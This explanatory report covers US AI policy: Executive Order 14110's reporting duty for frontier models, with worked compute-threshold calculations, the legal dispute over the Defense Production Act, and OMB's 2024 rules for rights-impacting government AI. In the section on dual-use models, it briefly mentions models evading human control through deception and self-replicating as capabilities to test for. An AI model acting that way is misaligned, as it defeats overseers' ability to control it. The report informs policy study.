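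The order went further than the Blueprint on policing in one respect, by requiring the attorney general to report within a year on AI in sentencing, bail, parole, surveillance, crime forecasting and forensic analysis, and to recommend safeguards and limits on its use. But the report would not change anything by itself, and the order's instruction to prevent discrimination in federal programs did not apply to agencies' civil or criminal enforcement powers.

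For private companies, Sections 7 and 8 of the order relied mostly on guidance. The Labor Department had to advise federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI to hire. That guidance would not cover a retailer with no federal contracts, though ordinary employment discrimination law would still apply. The order's definition of an agency left out independent regulators, so Biden "encouraged" them to act. For example, he encouraged the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to consider requiring lenders to check their models for bias.

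Section 10 was the firmest result for the rights-based framing. In it, Biden told OMB to require minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety, including, where appropriate, practices "derived from" the Blueprint and NIST's framework. The listed practices covered public consultation, data quality, disparate impact, notice, monitoring, and human review of adverse decisions. Friedler and Selbst argue that the memo OMB later issued descends directly from the Blueprint, and the "derived from" clause strongly supports their account. The civil rights groups that had campaigned for a binding Blueprint got much of what they wanted for government systems but far less for private ones.

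### What a count of the requirements shows

Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) identified 150 requirements in the order, about two thirds of them in Sections 4, 5 and 10. More than 50 federal bodies had lead responsibility for carrying out the requirements.

The institute also sorted the requirements by theme. The largest single theme was hiring AI experts into government, with 21 requirements, or 14 percent. Equity and civil rights also ranked near the top. The institute grouped three security themes together (safety standards and testing, infrastructure and cybersecurity, and weapons of mass destruction), and these totaled 23 requirements, or 15 percent.

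Even 23 overstates how much of the order was about frontier models, because it includes the Treasury's advice to banks and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Only eight of the tracker's 30 entries for Section 4 mention dual-use foundation models, large training runs or large computing clusters. The others cover subjects such as watermarks, federal data and military AI.

The institute itself warned that raw counts don't reflect large differences in scale between requirements. An instruction to consider a new visa rule counts as one requirement, as does the duty on AI developers to report their training plans and test results.

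Deadlines are a better measure of urgency. About 90 percent of the requirements in section 4 had a fixed date, compared with 64 percent in section 7 and 50 percent in the section on privacy. The institute's earlier research on AI orders had found that agencies verifiably carried out tasks with deadlines considerably more often than tasks without them. The difference between sections may partly reflect the kind of work, since a report can have a due date but civil rights enforcement is ongoing. Still, an overworked official would have felt more pressure from section 4.

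Nearly all the order's fixed deadlines fell within a year. The institute suggested that the administration might be hurrying because a new president could revoke the order.

### The dispute over priorities

The critics had published their case before the May meeting. Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and colleagues, who had written an influential 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, answered the Future of Life Institute in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* (2023). They argued that the institute's letter drew attention to hypothetical future systems and away from harm that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power. They therefore wanted policymakers to regulate the people and companies that build and deploy AI systems.

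Besides limited attention, the argument concerns companies' influence over policy. If the government sees the main danger as a future machine that nobody can control, the companies closest to building one look like indispensable experts, and it may invite them to help write the rules. The same companies look like defendants when the concern is a faulty product sold last year. The guest list in May gave critics some reason to worry about the companies' influence.

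Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had long supported work on catastrophic AI risk. In December, Bordelon reported that RAND, a research institute that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft Executive Order 14110.

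This is good evidence that people worried about catastrophe had access to the drafters. It does not show that they were wrong to worry, or that the White House would have done more for civil rights without them. Civil rights groups also depend on foundations, and they lobbied the White House too. It matters more whether one side's access changed what the other side got.

Defenders of the frontier-risk framing replied that some dangers leave no time to learn from experience. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, made this case with Yao and colleagues in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), six days before Biden signed the order. They argued that AI could soon outrun the institutions meant to control it, and that governments should prepare for the largest risks well before they appear. Courts cannot reverse an epidemic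 the way they can reverse a wrongful cut to someone's benefits. If safeguards take years to build, a government that waits for the first disaster will start building them too late.

That reasoning holds even if a catastrophe is unlikely, provided the loss would be great enough and the precautions are not too burdensome. Its weakness is that it sets no clear limit, since almost any imagined disaster could justify some precaution. The order partly addressed this by calling, in much of section 4, for tests, reports and assessments that could show a danger was smaller than people feared. The defenders also did not ask anyone to ignore existing harms, and Bengio, Hinton and colleagues discussed social injustice alongside loss of control.

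In a speech in London on November 1, Vice President Kamala Harris refused to choose between civil rights and frontier risk, and called for action on the full spectrum of AI risk. If a faulty algorithm throws an older person off a health plan, she asked, is that not existential for that person? The best argument for her position is that testing before release, outside scrutiny and a named person in charge are useful against both a biased eligibility tool and a model that can help build a weapon. Her position is less convincing on resources, since an evaluator who spends a month on biological weapons can't spend the same month on benefits software.

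### Did frontier risk displace civil rights?

The dates are mostly evidence against the critics' view. Biden signed the equity order before GPT-4 was released to the public. The four enforcement agencies made their joint pledge a month after the pause letter, and OMB announced its rules for government AI the same day the chief executives came to the White House.

OMB's delay is the best evidence that attention to frontier models slowed work on civil rights. OMB had promised a draft memo for the summer but did not publish it until November 1, and in the meantime the White House obtained two rounds of voluntary promises from companies. But OMB was already more than a year late with the final memo when ChatGPT appeared, and voluntary promises are quicker to arrange than rules that bind every agency. Executive Order 14110 then gave OMB 150 days to issue the final memo, and OMB did so on the last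 day. Although critics associated the order with catastrophic risk, it probably sped up the memo's protections for rights.

The text of the order gives the critics a stronger case on private companies. Among these, Biden directly imposed new duties only on developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters. Until NIST wrote its testing guidance, developers had to report red-teaming results on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. These closely match four of the five topics in the July commitments but omit the fifth, bias and discrimination.

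The law explains part of this imbalance. The Defense Production Act let Biden demand information for national defense, but he had no comparable emergency power over résumé filters or tenant scores. Civil rights statutes already covered many of those uses, so guidance on them had some legal force. But the law does not explain why the order dropped bias from the list of test results, since the same companies had already agreed to test for it and the order's definition of red-teaming included discriminatory outputs. The administration kept civil rights in its plans for government AI but gave it less weight in its demands on the leading developers.

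## The duty to report on dual-use foundation models

In section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make companies report on very large AI models and computing clusters. Leading developers had to tell the government what they were training, how they protected it and what their tests for dangerous abilities had found. They did not need permission to train or release anything. The duty was light but compulsory, unlike the Blueprint's principles and the commitments of July 2023.

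### The definition

The duty applied to dual-use foundation models, meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at seriously dangerous tasks. The full definition in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) adds that developers generally train these models by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data rather than from labels written by people.

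The exact wording of Biden's three examples of dangerous tasks makes them fairly narrow:

- **Weapons.** The model has to lower the barrier substantially for non-experts. One that only saves time for an experienced weapons scientist does not fit.
- **Cyber operations.** The model has to automate both the discovery and the exploitation of software flaws, against a wide range of targets. A tool that finds bugs in one program does not fit.
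- **Evasion of human control.** The phrase "through means of deception or obfuscation" leaves open whether the model or the person using it does the deceiving.

The examples were introduced by the words "such as", so other serious dangers could also qualify. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so a developer could not avoid the duty by training its model to refuse dangerous requests.

The government wanted to know about training in advance, before there was a model to test. The order therefore applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential" dual-use foundation models, and it used computing power to identify these models.

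### What companies had to report

Developers had to give the government three kinds of information "on an ongoing basis":

1. **Training.** They had to describe current and planned training, including the physical and digital protections that kept sophisticated attackers from tampering with it.
2. **Model weights.** They had to say who owned the weights, who held them and how the holder protected them. The owner and the holder can differ, for instance when a developer keeps its weights in another company's data center.
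3. **Red-team results.** They had to report how the model performed in tests based on guidance that NIST was to write, and what they had done to improve its safety and security.

Until NIST finished its guidance, the third item covered the results of any tests a company had conducted on the four subjects already mentioned, from biological weapons to self-replication. A careful developer had to report any alarming results, but the order did not require testing, so a developer that had run no tests had nothing to report under this item.

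Shepardson (2024) reported for Reuters that developers had to share their test results with the government before public release. Section 4.2 sets no such deadline, although a company that reported its planned training would have alerted the government well before a release.

Anyone, including individuals, who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had a separate duty to report its existence, location and computing power. This duty applied even if they never trained a model themselves, so the government could learn of places where someone else might train one.

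The rest of section 4.2 dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies and rested on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Commerce had to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information and check their customers' identities. Commerce had proposed such a rule by late January 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

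### The thresholds and how to calculate them

Commerce was to set the technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the director of national intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until it did so, three interim thresholds applied:

- for most models, more than 10^26 operations in training (a 1 followed by 26 zeros);
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations;
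- for clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, on machines in a single data center with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The thresholds for models are totals for a whole training run, while the threshold for clusters is a speed.

A common approximation for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to process the text, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

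Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion (10^12) parameters on 20 trillion (2×10^13) tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by 6 gives 1.2×10^26 operations, which is 20 percent above the threshold of 10^26. With 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 9×10^25, and the developer would not have to report the model.

This threshold was far above the amount of computation developers had used a few years earlier. *The AI Executive Order*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that training the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, took 3.14×10^23 operations, about 1/318 of the threshold. The alert also relays an account of a briefing at which a Biden official said that the threshold should exclude existing models and probably cover the next generation.

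The biological threshold is a thousand times lower. A model with 2 billion parameters would cross it after training on 10 trillion tokens of DNA, because 6 × 2×10^9 × 10^13 is 1.2×10^23. That model has too few parameters to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, and it might do nothing except biology. Morrison Foerster suggested that any model above a threshold necessarily met the definition, but this is hard to square with the text in a case like this one. It seems the drafters wanted reports on specialized biology models but did not adjust the definition to include them.

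At full capacity, a cluster exactly at the threshold can do 10^26 operations in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. No real training run reaches full capacity, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 percent of capacity, the same run would take 29 days.

The number of chips in such a cluster depends on how their speed is measured. Morrison Foerster gives the speed of an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, as 1,979 trillion operations per second, so about 50,500 of them would reach the threshold. This figure, which comes from Nvidia, assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, the chip runs at about half that speed, and the threshold is roughly 101,000 chips. The order did not say which figure to use.

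### The survey of January 2024

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, used its existing program of surveying industries that matter to national defense to meet Biden's 90-day deadline. BIS later wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that it had issued a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. At the time, Shepardson reported that the department still planned to send the requests and would give companies 30 days to answer. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Reuters that she would regard a company's unwillingness to comply as "a red flag".

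BIS could act this quickly because the Defense Production Act allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and the president had delegated that power to Commerce. A survey did not require months of rulemaking. But it recorded a company's plans at only one moment, and Biden had asked for continuing reports. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described the survey as a pilot.

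The public learned little from the survey. The act generally bars the government from publishing companies' answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defense. When BIS proposed a permanent reporting system that September, it did not name the companies it had surveyed or describe their answers.

### The rule BIS proposed

BIS published its proposal on September 11, 2024 and accepted comments for a month. It would have replaced the single survey with quarterly reporting:

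1. A developer or cluster owner would email BIS by January 15, April 15, July 15 or October 15 if it planned to cross a threshold in the next six months.
2. BIS would send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. It would have seven days to answer any follow-up questions, unless BIS gave it more time.
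4. A company with nothing new to report would confirm this every quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row, it could stop.

A developer planning to start the training run of 1.2×10^26 operations in September would have to notify BIS by April 15, since that notice covers plans up to October 15. The government would therefore know about the run almost five months before it started, and could ask about security while the developer still had time to improve it.

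The rule would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centers would have counted as companies.

BIS kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but left biological models for a separate survey. It changed the test for clusters more, raising the networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude large collections of machines with slower connections. It also dropped the words requiring the machines to be in a single data center, so an owner could not necessarily avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between two buildings. Speed would be measured without sparsity, so a cluster of H100s would need the higher number of chips to reach the threshold.

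BIS also followed industry practice in counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. If it had counted them as one, the model in the example would have totaled 6×10^25 operations and been exempt.

The questions would have gone somewhat further than Biden's order. BIS listed a fourth topic, "other information" about the safety and reliability of models or about risks to national security, and attributed it to section 4.2, but the order contains only the three kinds of information described above. BIS also said that its questions need not be limited to the four topics, so a company would have found it hard to predict what it might have to disclose.

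Few companies would have had to report. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them wealthy technology companies. It estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year, which for 15 companies is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

Security was a more serious concern than paperwork. At a House hearing in March 2024, subcommittee chairwoman Nancy Mace cited a warning from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that the reports would give foreign hackers a target list (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). A single government file on where the largest clusters are and how the most valuable models are protected would attract spies. BIS promised confidentiality and asked for advice on how to collect and store the information, but a promise not to publish a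 file does little to protect it from theft. BIS had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Which models crossed 10^26

BIS observed in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use." It cited an April 2024 report by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI. The largest models in its database at that point were GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at about a fifth of the threshold, and Google's Gemini Ultra, which it puts at about half.

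Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that Grok-3 was the first model to cross the threshold. Elon Musk's company xAI released it in February 2025, after Trump had revoked the order.

| Model | Release | Estimated training operations | Relative to 10^26 | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 0.21 times | Low precision |
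| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | 4.6 times | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4×10^25 | 0.64 times | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5×10^26 | 1.5 times | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5×10^26 | About 5 times | Not graded |

The two Grok models are well above the threshold, but it is uncertain whether GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 exceed it. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI may infer training compute from benchmark scores, and in its own checks this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put GPT-4.5 anywhere from 2.9×10^25 to 1.4×10^26. For Claude Opus 4, the probable range from Epoch AI's reasoning is 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, which also includes the threshold.

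xAI may have had to report Grok-3 under Biden's order, even though it released the model after the order ended. A cluster exactly at the order's threshold would need 53 days at full use to perform Grok-3's 4.6×10^26 training operations. Unless xAI had a much faster cluster, it must have started training while the order was still in force, and the duty to report covered planned and current training. Because the reports were confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether xAI filed one.

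The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) reports that Grok 4 was the largest model to date in September 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, and that developers often keep the exact amount of training compute secret. An undated Epoch AI summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. This is probably out of date, since the data center that the summary lists as the largest has less than half the capacity of the current largest.

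The list has very likely grown since. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Computing clusters have outgrown their threshold even faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the largest known data center has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At full use, it could do 10^26 operations in about 19 hours.

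### Whether the Defense Production Act reached this far

From early 2024, critics attacked the duty's legal basis in the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act during the Korean War to secure the steel, weapons and other goods the government needed. Title I lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other business, and Title III authorizes loans and subsidies for new production capacity. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that Biden instead relied on the power in Title VII to gather information.

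At the March 2024 hearing, Mace asked what reports on AI models had to do with defense production. She said that the country was not at war and that the emergency had no natural end because AI would never go away. She and a witness, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, cited a letter to the commerce secretary in which 20 state attorneys general argued that the Defense Production Act lets the government promote production but not control access to an emerging technology. Thierer said the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head" by curtailing innovation with a law meant to encourage production.

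*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), written for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, made the fullest legal case against the reporting duty. Mehra conceded that the act gives the president broad power to demand whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", but only to administer or enforce the act, which is about supplying national defense. Past presidents used it for specific shortages, such as ventilators and masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, but AI was not in short supply. Mehra expected courts to ask for a clear link between the order and the act's purposes, as a federal appeals court had done in a 1990s case about a different law. Courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

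BIS replied in its proposed rule that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already use AI, and that more capable models could improve their products. BIS argued that the government therefore needs to know who is building such models. The government needs test results because an unreliable model could cause accidents in military use, and security details because an enemy could disable or manipulate a model that the military depends on. It also has to prepare for enemies who use these models to develop weapons. BIS pointed out that the act expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support national defense.

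BIS has the stronger argument about shortages, because a study of an industry's capabilities does not require a shortage. The act's definition of national defense also includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, which makes questions about cyberattacks easy to justify. Mehra's claim that the duty rested on vague concerns about bias and ethics is weak. Its supporting quotations come from the order's opening sections, while section 4.2 covered weapons, software flaws and security and never mentioned bias.

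The major questions argument is also doubtful if BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours was right. Mehra expected significant costs but had no dollar figures.

Other facts support the critics' case. BIS said in its press release that the information would be vital for ensuring that AI meets "stringent standards for safety and reliability", which sounds more like regulation than an industrial survey. Quarterly reporting with no end date also resembles supervision. The open-ended fourth topic would have been the hardest part to defend in court. The three topics in Biden's order had a stronger legal basis, and Mehra thought courts would probably accept a narrower order requiring companies to disclose security weaknesses that foreign adversaries could exploit. No court ruled on the question before the order ended.

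Supporters acknowledged that the act had limits. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists the act among the most promising existing powers, but says that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. The government can use the act's information power to learn that a model is dangerous, but not to stop its release.

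The argument over the Defense Production Act returned in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, which is far more coercive than the power Biden had used and Republicans had criticized. Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act does not apply to AI at all, but it did not settle whether the government could make a company change its product or its terms. Later in 2026, during discussion of compulsory vetting for new models, Lawfare again named the act as a possible legal basis.

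### Whether compute measures danger

The reasons for counting the operations used to train a model are mostly practical, since the count can't show whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for a model's abilities because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks. A developer can also estimate the total before training begins, since it has to reserve the chips. A high threshold exempts small companies and most academic researchers without anyone having to examine their models.

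The best evidence against the proxy comes from OpenAI's models of 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks, including coding. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, which follows the main stage of training on a large body of data. Epoch AI roughly estimates that new methods for training models to reason allowed the same performance with a tenth of the compute in the main stage.

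A tenfold saving would cut the example run from 1.2×10^26 operations to about 1.2×10^25, plus whatever post-training adds. A model with the same abilities, and presumably the same dangers, could therefore be far below the reporting threshold.

Training compute can also overstate a model's capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, even though its main training stage was the largest to date. An official who ranked models by compute in 2025 would have put Grok 4 well ahead of rivals that were about as capable.

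Defenders can reply that the threshold only decided which companies had to report. Once a developer reported, the government could look at its red-team results, which are much better evidence of danger than the threshold. An unnecessary report on a harmless giant model takes some staff time. But this reply does not address dangerous models below the threshold, because their developers would not have to report their results.

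Biden's order told Commerce to update the thresholds regularly, but reducing one kind of error would increase the other. A higher threshold would keep the number of reports manageable but miss more of the efficient models, while a lower one would catch those models along with many ordinary ones. Epoch AI projected more than 200 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2030 and warned that such a threshold could become difficult to operate. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify models with systemic risk, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models at or above that level.

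Morrison Foerster predicted that some companies would build models just below the threshold to avoid sharing sensitive information, much as Nvidia had designed chips to fall just under the limits in US export controls. They could do so without breaking the rules. Epoch AI notes that a developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and asks whether the large model's compute should count toward the smaller one's total. BIS defined training to include post-training but did not address this.

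The lower biological threshold partly addressed this problem because it considered a model's training data as well as the computing used to train it. The order had no similar threshold for cyberattacks or evasion of human control, where dangerous abilities may come from the same data and methods that make a model good at ordinary programming. Testing abilities directly would address this better, and the classified cyber benchmark in Trump's June 2026 order takes that approach. But tests can only be run once a model exists, while a compute threshold can alert the government before training starts.

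## OMB's 2024 rules for government AI that affects rights

On March 28, 2024, OMB director Shalanda Young issued memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). It set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI systems of any size, while the Commerce Department was questioning developers about their largest models. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to adopt safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety. They had to stop using any system that lacked the required safeguards, unless they had an extension or a waiver.

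The procedure has five steps:

1. The agency lists its uses of AI in a public inventory and updates the list at least once a year.
2. It checks each use against OMB's definitions of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, and against two lists of uses that OMB presumed to fall under them.
3. It applies a set of minimum practices to every use that is covered.
4. If it needs more time, it asks OMB for an extension of up to a year. If a particular practice would do more harm than good, or would seriously obstruct critical work, the agency can waive that practice.
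5. Failing all of this, it stops using the AI until it complies.

Each agency also had 60 days to name a chief AI officer to run the process. Young made that officer responsible for both promoting AI in the agency and managing its risks, so the person who could waive a safeguard for a system also had a reason to want that system in use.

### How parts of the Blueprint became binding

OSTP could not make agencies follow the Blueprint, but OMB could issue rules that bound them. Congress had largely let the White House decide how strict OMB's memo would be, and Biden used that freedom in section 10 of Executive Order 14110 to tell OMB to base its minimum practices partly on the Blueprint.

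Friedler and Selbst observe that OMB could have relied more on NIST's framework, which Biden named in the same sentence as the Blueprint. OMB instead followed OSTP and named the effects on people that every agency had to guard against, rather than leaving that choice to each agency.

Much of the wording is the same in both documents:

- **Scope.** Both cover effects on civil rights, on equal opportunities and on access to services, in that order. Both include "protections from discrimination, excessive punishment" and unlawful surveillance.
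- **Testing.** Both say that testing "should follow domain-specific best practices, when available", in conditions that "mirror as closely as possible" those of real use.
- **Appeals.** Both call for "timely human consideration" through "a fallback and escalation system" when someone wants to contest a result.

None of OMB's minimum practices corresponds to the Blueprint's principle of data privacy. Friedler and Selbst's insider explanation is that some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 already covered data privacy, and that a different office within OMB handles it.

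OMB's memo also weakened two other OSTP expectations. OSTP had wanted only fully transparent models to be used where the consequences are high or the public expects extensive oversight, as in criminal justice. OMB accepted that an exact explanation of an AI decision may be technically impossible and let agencies describe the data, the design and the setting instead. OSTP had also wanted journalists and researchers to be able to examine systems. OMB's memo allowed the "independent" evaluator to be the agency's own chief AI officer or oversight board, as long as the evaluator had not been directly involved in developing the system.

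### Which systems the memo covered

OMB took its definition of AI from a 2018 defense statute and added that no system is too simple to qualify, so even a logistic regression with a few variables counts as AI. The definition excludes software that only follows rules written by people, however complicated those rules are.

Whether a tool counts as AI can matter a great deal to the people it affects. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, uses a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment on people it has arrested. The tool draws on a person's criminal history, ties to the community and special vulnerabilities to recommend certain detention decisions. Eric Hysen, then the department's chief AI officer, explained in *AI at DHS* (2024) that the department did not consider the tool to be AI, so the memo did not apply to it. OSTP's broader definition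 of an automated system would have included it.

OMB's 2024 rules define two categories of AI, rights-impacting and safety-impacting, and a system can fall into both. AI is rights-impacting if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or organization, and that decision or action has a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. AI is safety-impacting if its output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

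OMB listed 14 groups of uses that it presumed to affect rights and 14 that it presumed to affect safety, so that agencies would not have to argue every case from the beginning. The rights list includes forecasting crime, assessing immigrants' risk, screening tenants, hiring, scoring credit and detecting benefit fraud. The safety list includes controlling dams, power grids, nuclear reactors and vehicles. Most medical uses are on both lists.

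The presumption applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, a lower bar than the definition itself, which required the AI to be a principal basis for the outcome. A chief AI officer could therefore remove a use by showing, in a written risk assessment specific to that system, that it did not meet the definition. The officer could not delegate this decision, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary where the law allowed.

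Hysen removed 27 uses in this way. One easy case was a tool that checks whether the photo an applicant uploads for a work permit is good enough to print. It warns the applicant about a poor photo, but the applicant can submit it anyway, and the result doesn't affect the application.

The surveillance towers along the border were harder to classify. Their software detects whether an object is a person, and border agents review every alert before anyone acts. Hysen concluded that the software was not a principal basis for a decision affecting rights, but wrote that this would change if it predicted who was a smuggler or sent agents out automatically. An alert can still lead an agent to take an interest in someone. Hysen still told the border agency to apply the minimum practices to the towers by February 1, 2025, because of public interest in them.

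### The minimum practices

For all covered AI, whether it affects rights or safety, an agency had to:

- write an impact assessment setting out the system's purpose, expected benefits, risks and the quality of its data;
- test the system in conditions close to real use;
- have someone outside the development team review the assessment and the test results;
- monitor the system for declining performance and for changes in its effects;
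- review its risks and repeat the tests at least once a year, and after any major change;
- reduce new risks, and stop using the system if they remain unacceptable;
- train the staff who use it, including against automation bias;
- decide which actions the AI may not take without a person's involvement;
- describe the system in plain language in the inventory, and tell people who use a service that relies on it.

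Agencies had to follow six more practices for rights-impacting AI. They had to look for data that could stand in for race, sex or another protected trait, test whether the system worked significantly worse for some groups, and reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If an agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI for decisions. Agencies also had to consult the communities affected and keep monitoring for discrimination after launch.

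The other three practices concerned the individual. An agency had to notify people when its AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits, and tell them how to contact the agency and how to appeal if an appeal was available. It had to give them a way to have a person reconsider the decision. It also had to let people opt out of the AI in favor of a human alternative.

OMB qualified these individual protections more heavily than the technical ones. Agencies had to offer human review and an opt-out only "where practicable". They did not have to offer an opt-out from AI used solely to detect fraud, respond to cybersecurity incidents or conduct criminal investigations. A chief AI officer could also waive the opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair or would cause the agency undue hardship.

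Opting out of face recognition is practical at airports because an officer can check an identity document by eye. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) offered this choice before the memo. According to Government Executive (2024), TSA gave OMB examples of how it handled opt-out requests, and had put up signs and messages at the more than 80 airports using face scans to tell travelers that the scans were optional. A spokesperson said the policy, "if anything", codified what TSA was doing.

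### What commenters changed

Some of the memo's qualifications came from public comments on the draft. OMB received 208 written submissions by December 5, 2023. Many commenters thought the original deadline of August 1, 2024, was too soon, and OMB moved it to December 1.

The largest disagreement was over whether to ban some uses. Commenters proposed banning predictive policing, emotion recognition and software that predicts individuals' risk in law enforcement and immigration. OMB refused, saying agencies already had to stop using any AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks, a judgment left to the agency that wants the tool. In response to concerns about face recognition, OMB did expand its list of uses presumed to affect rights to include biometric identification of suspects, missing persons and victims, and the scanning of crowds in public places.

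Some commenters also wanted OMB to abolish waivers or limit their duration. OMB kept them without a time limit, but required chief AI officers to certify every year that they were still valid and to publish the reasons for each waiver.

Other commenters asked for a complete list of covered uses, or for several tiers of risk like those in the European Union's AI Act. OMB replied that risk depends too much on context for a complete list. Elsewhere in its response, it gave the example of a program that summarizes text, which needs different tests for news articles than for veterans' applications for benefits.

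Suppliers objected to documenting all the data behind large models, saying this could be infeasible and expose trade secrets. OMB said that an agency unable to obtain the data could accept "sufficient descriptive information" instead. It kept some requirements for suppliers' data because flawed training data can cause errors later.

Commenters disagreed about demographic data. An agency cannot easily test whether a system works worse for Black applicants without knowing which applicants are Black, but collecting that information creates privacy risks. OMB settled on steps that agencies could take with data they could readily access. This avoided new data collection but left some disparities hard to measure.

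### A suicide risk score, step by step

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a model called REACH VET to find patients at high risk of suicide. According to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026), it flags the 0.1 percent with the highest predicted risk so that clinicians can review their care. VA's Worthington (2024) told Congress that the program had identified more than 117,000 veterans since 2017.

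VA first had to list the model in its inventory and classify it. Suicide risk assessment is on OMB's lists of uses presumed to affect safety and rights. Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI suicide prevention tools aren't meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025) reports that VA classed all its suicide prevention tools as affecting both. All the minimum practices therefore applied, although VA could have argued that clinicians, rather than the score, decide on a patient's care.

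The impact assessment required VA to consider what could go wrong. Friedler and Selbst reproduce the inventory entry, which names three main concerns:

- clinicians might rely too much on the score, so VA shows them which risk factors produced it;
- the program might take up time that clinicians could use better elsewhere, so VA keeps evaluating its efficiency;
- a biased model might direct care unfairly, so VA compares its performance across demographic groups and tries to correct or compensate for differences.

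VA also reported that county coroners may have misclassified some of the recorded causes of death that the model learns from.

As evidence that the system worked, Worthington told Congress that VA's evaluation had associated the program with more outpatient visits, more safety plans and fewer mental health admissions and emergency visits. These results are encouraging, but an association alone doesn't prove that the program caused them. They also concern the whole program rather than the accuracy of the score.

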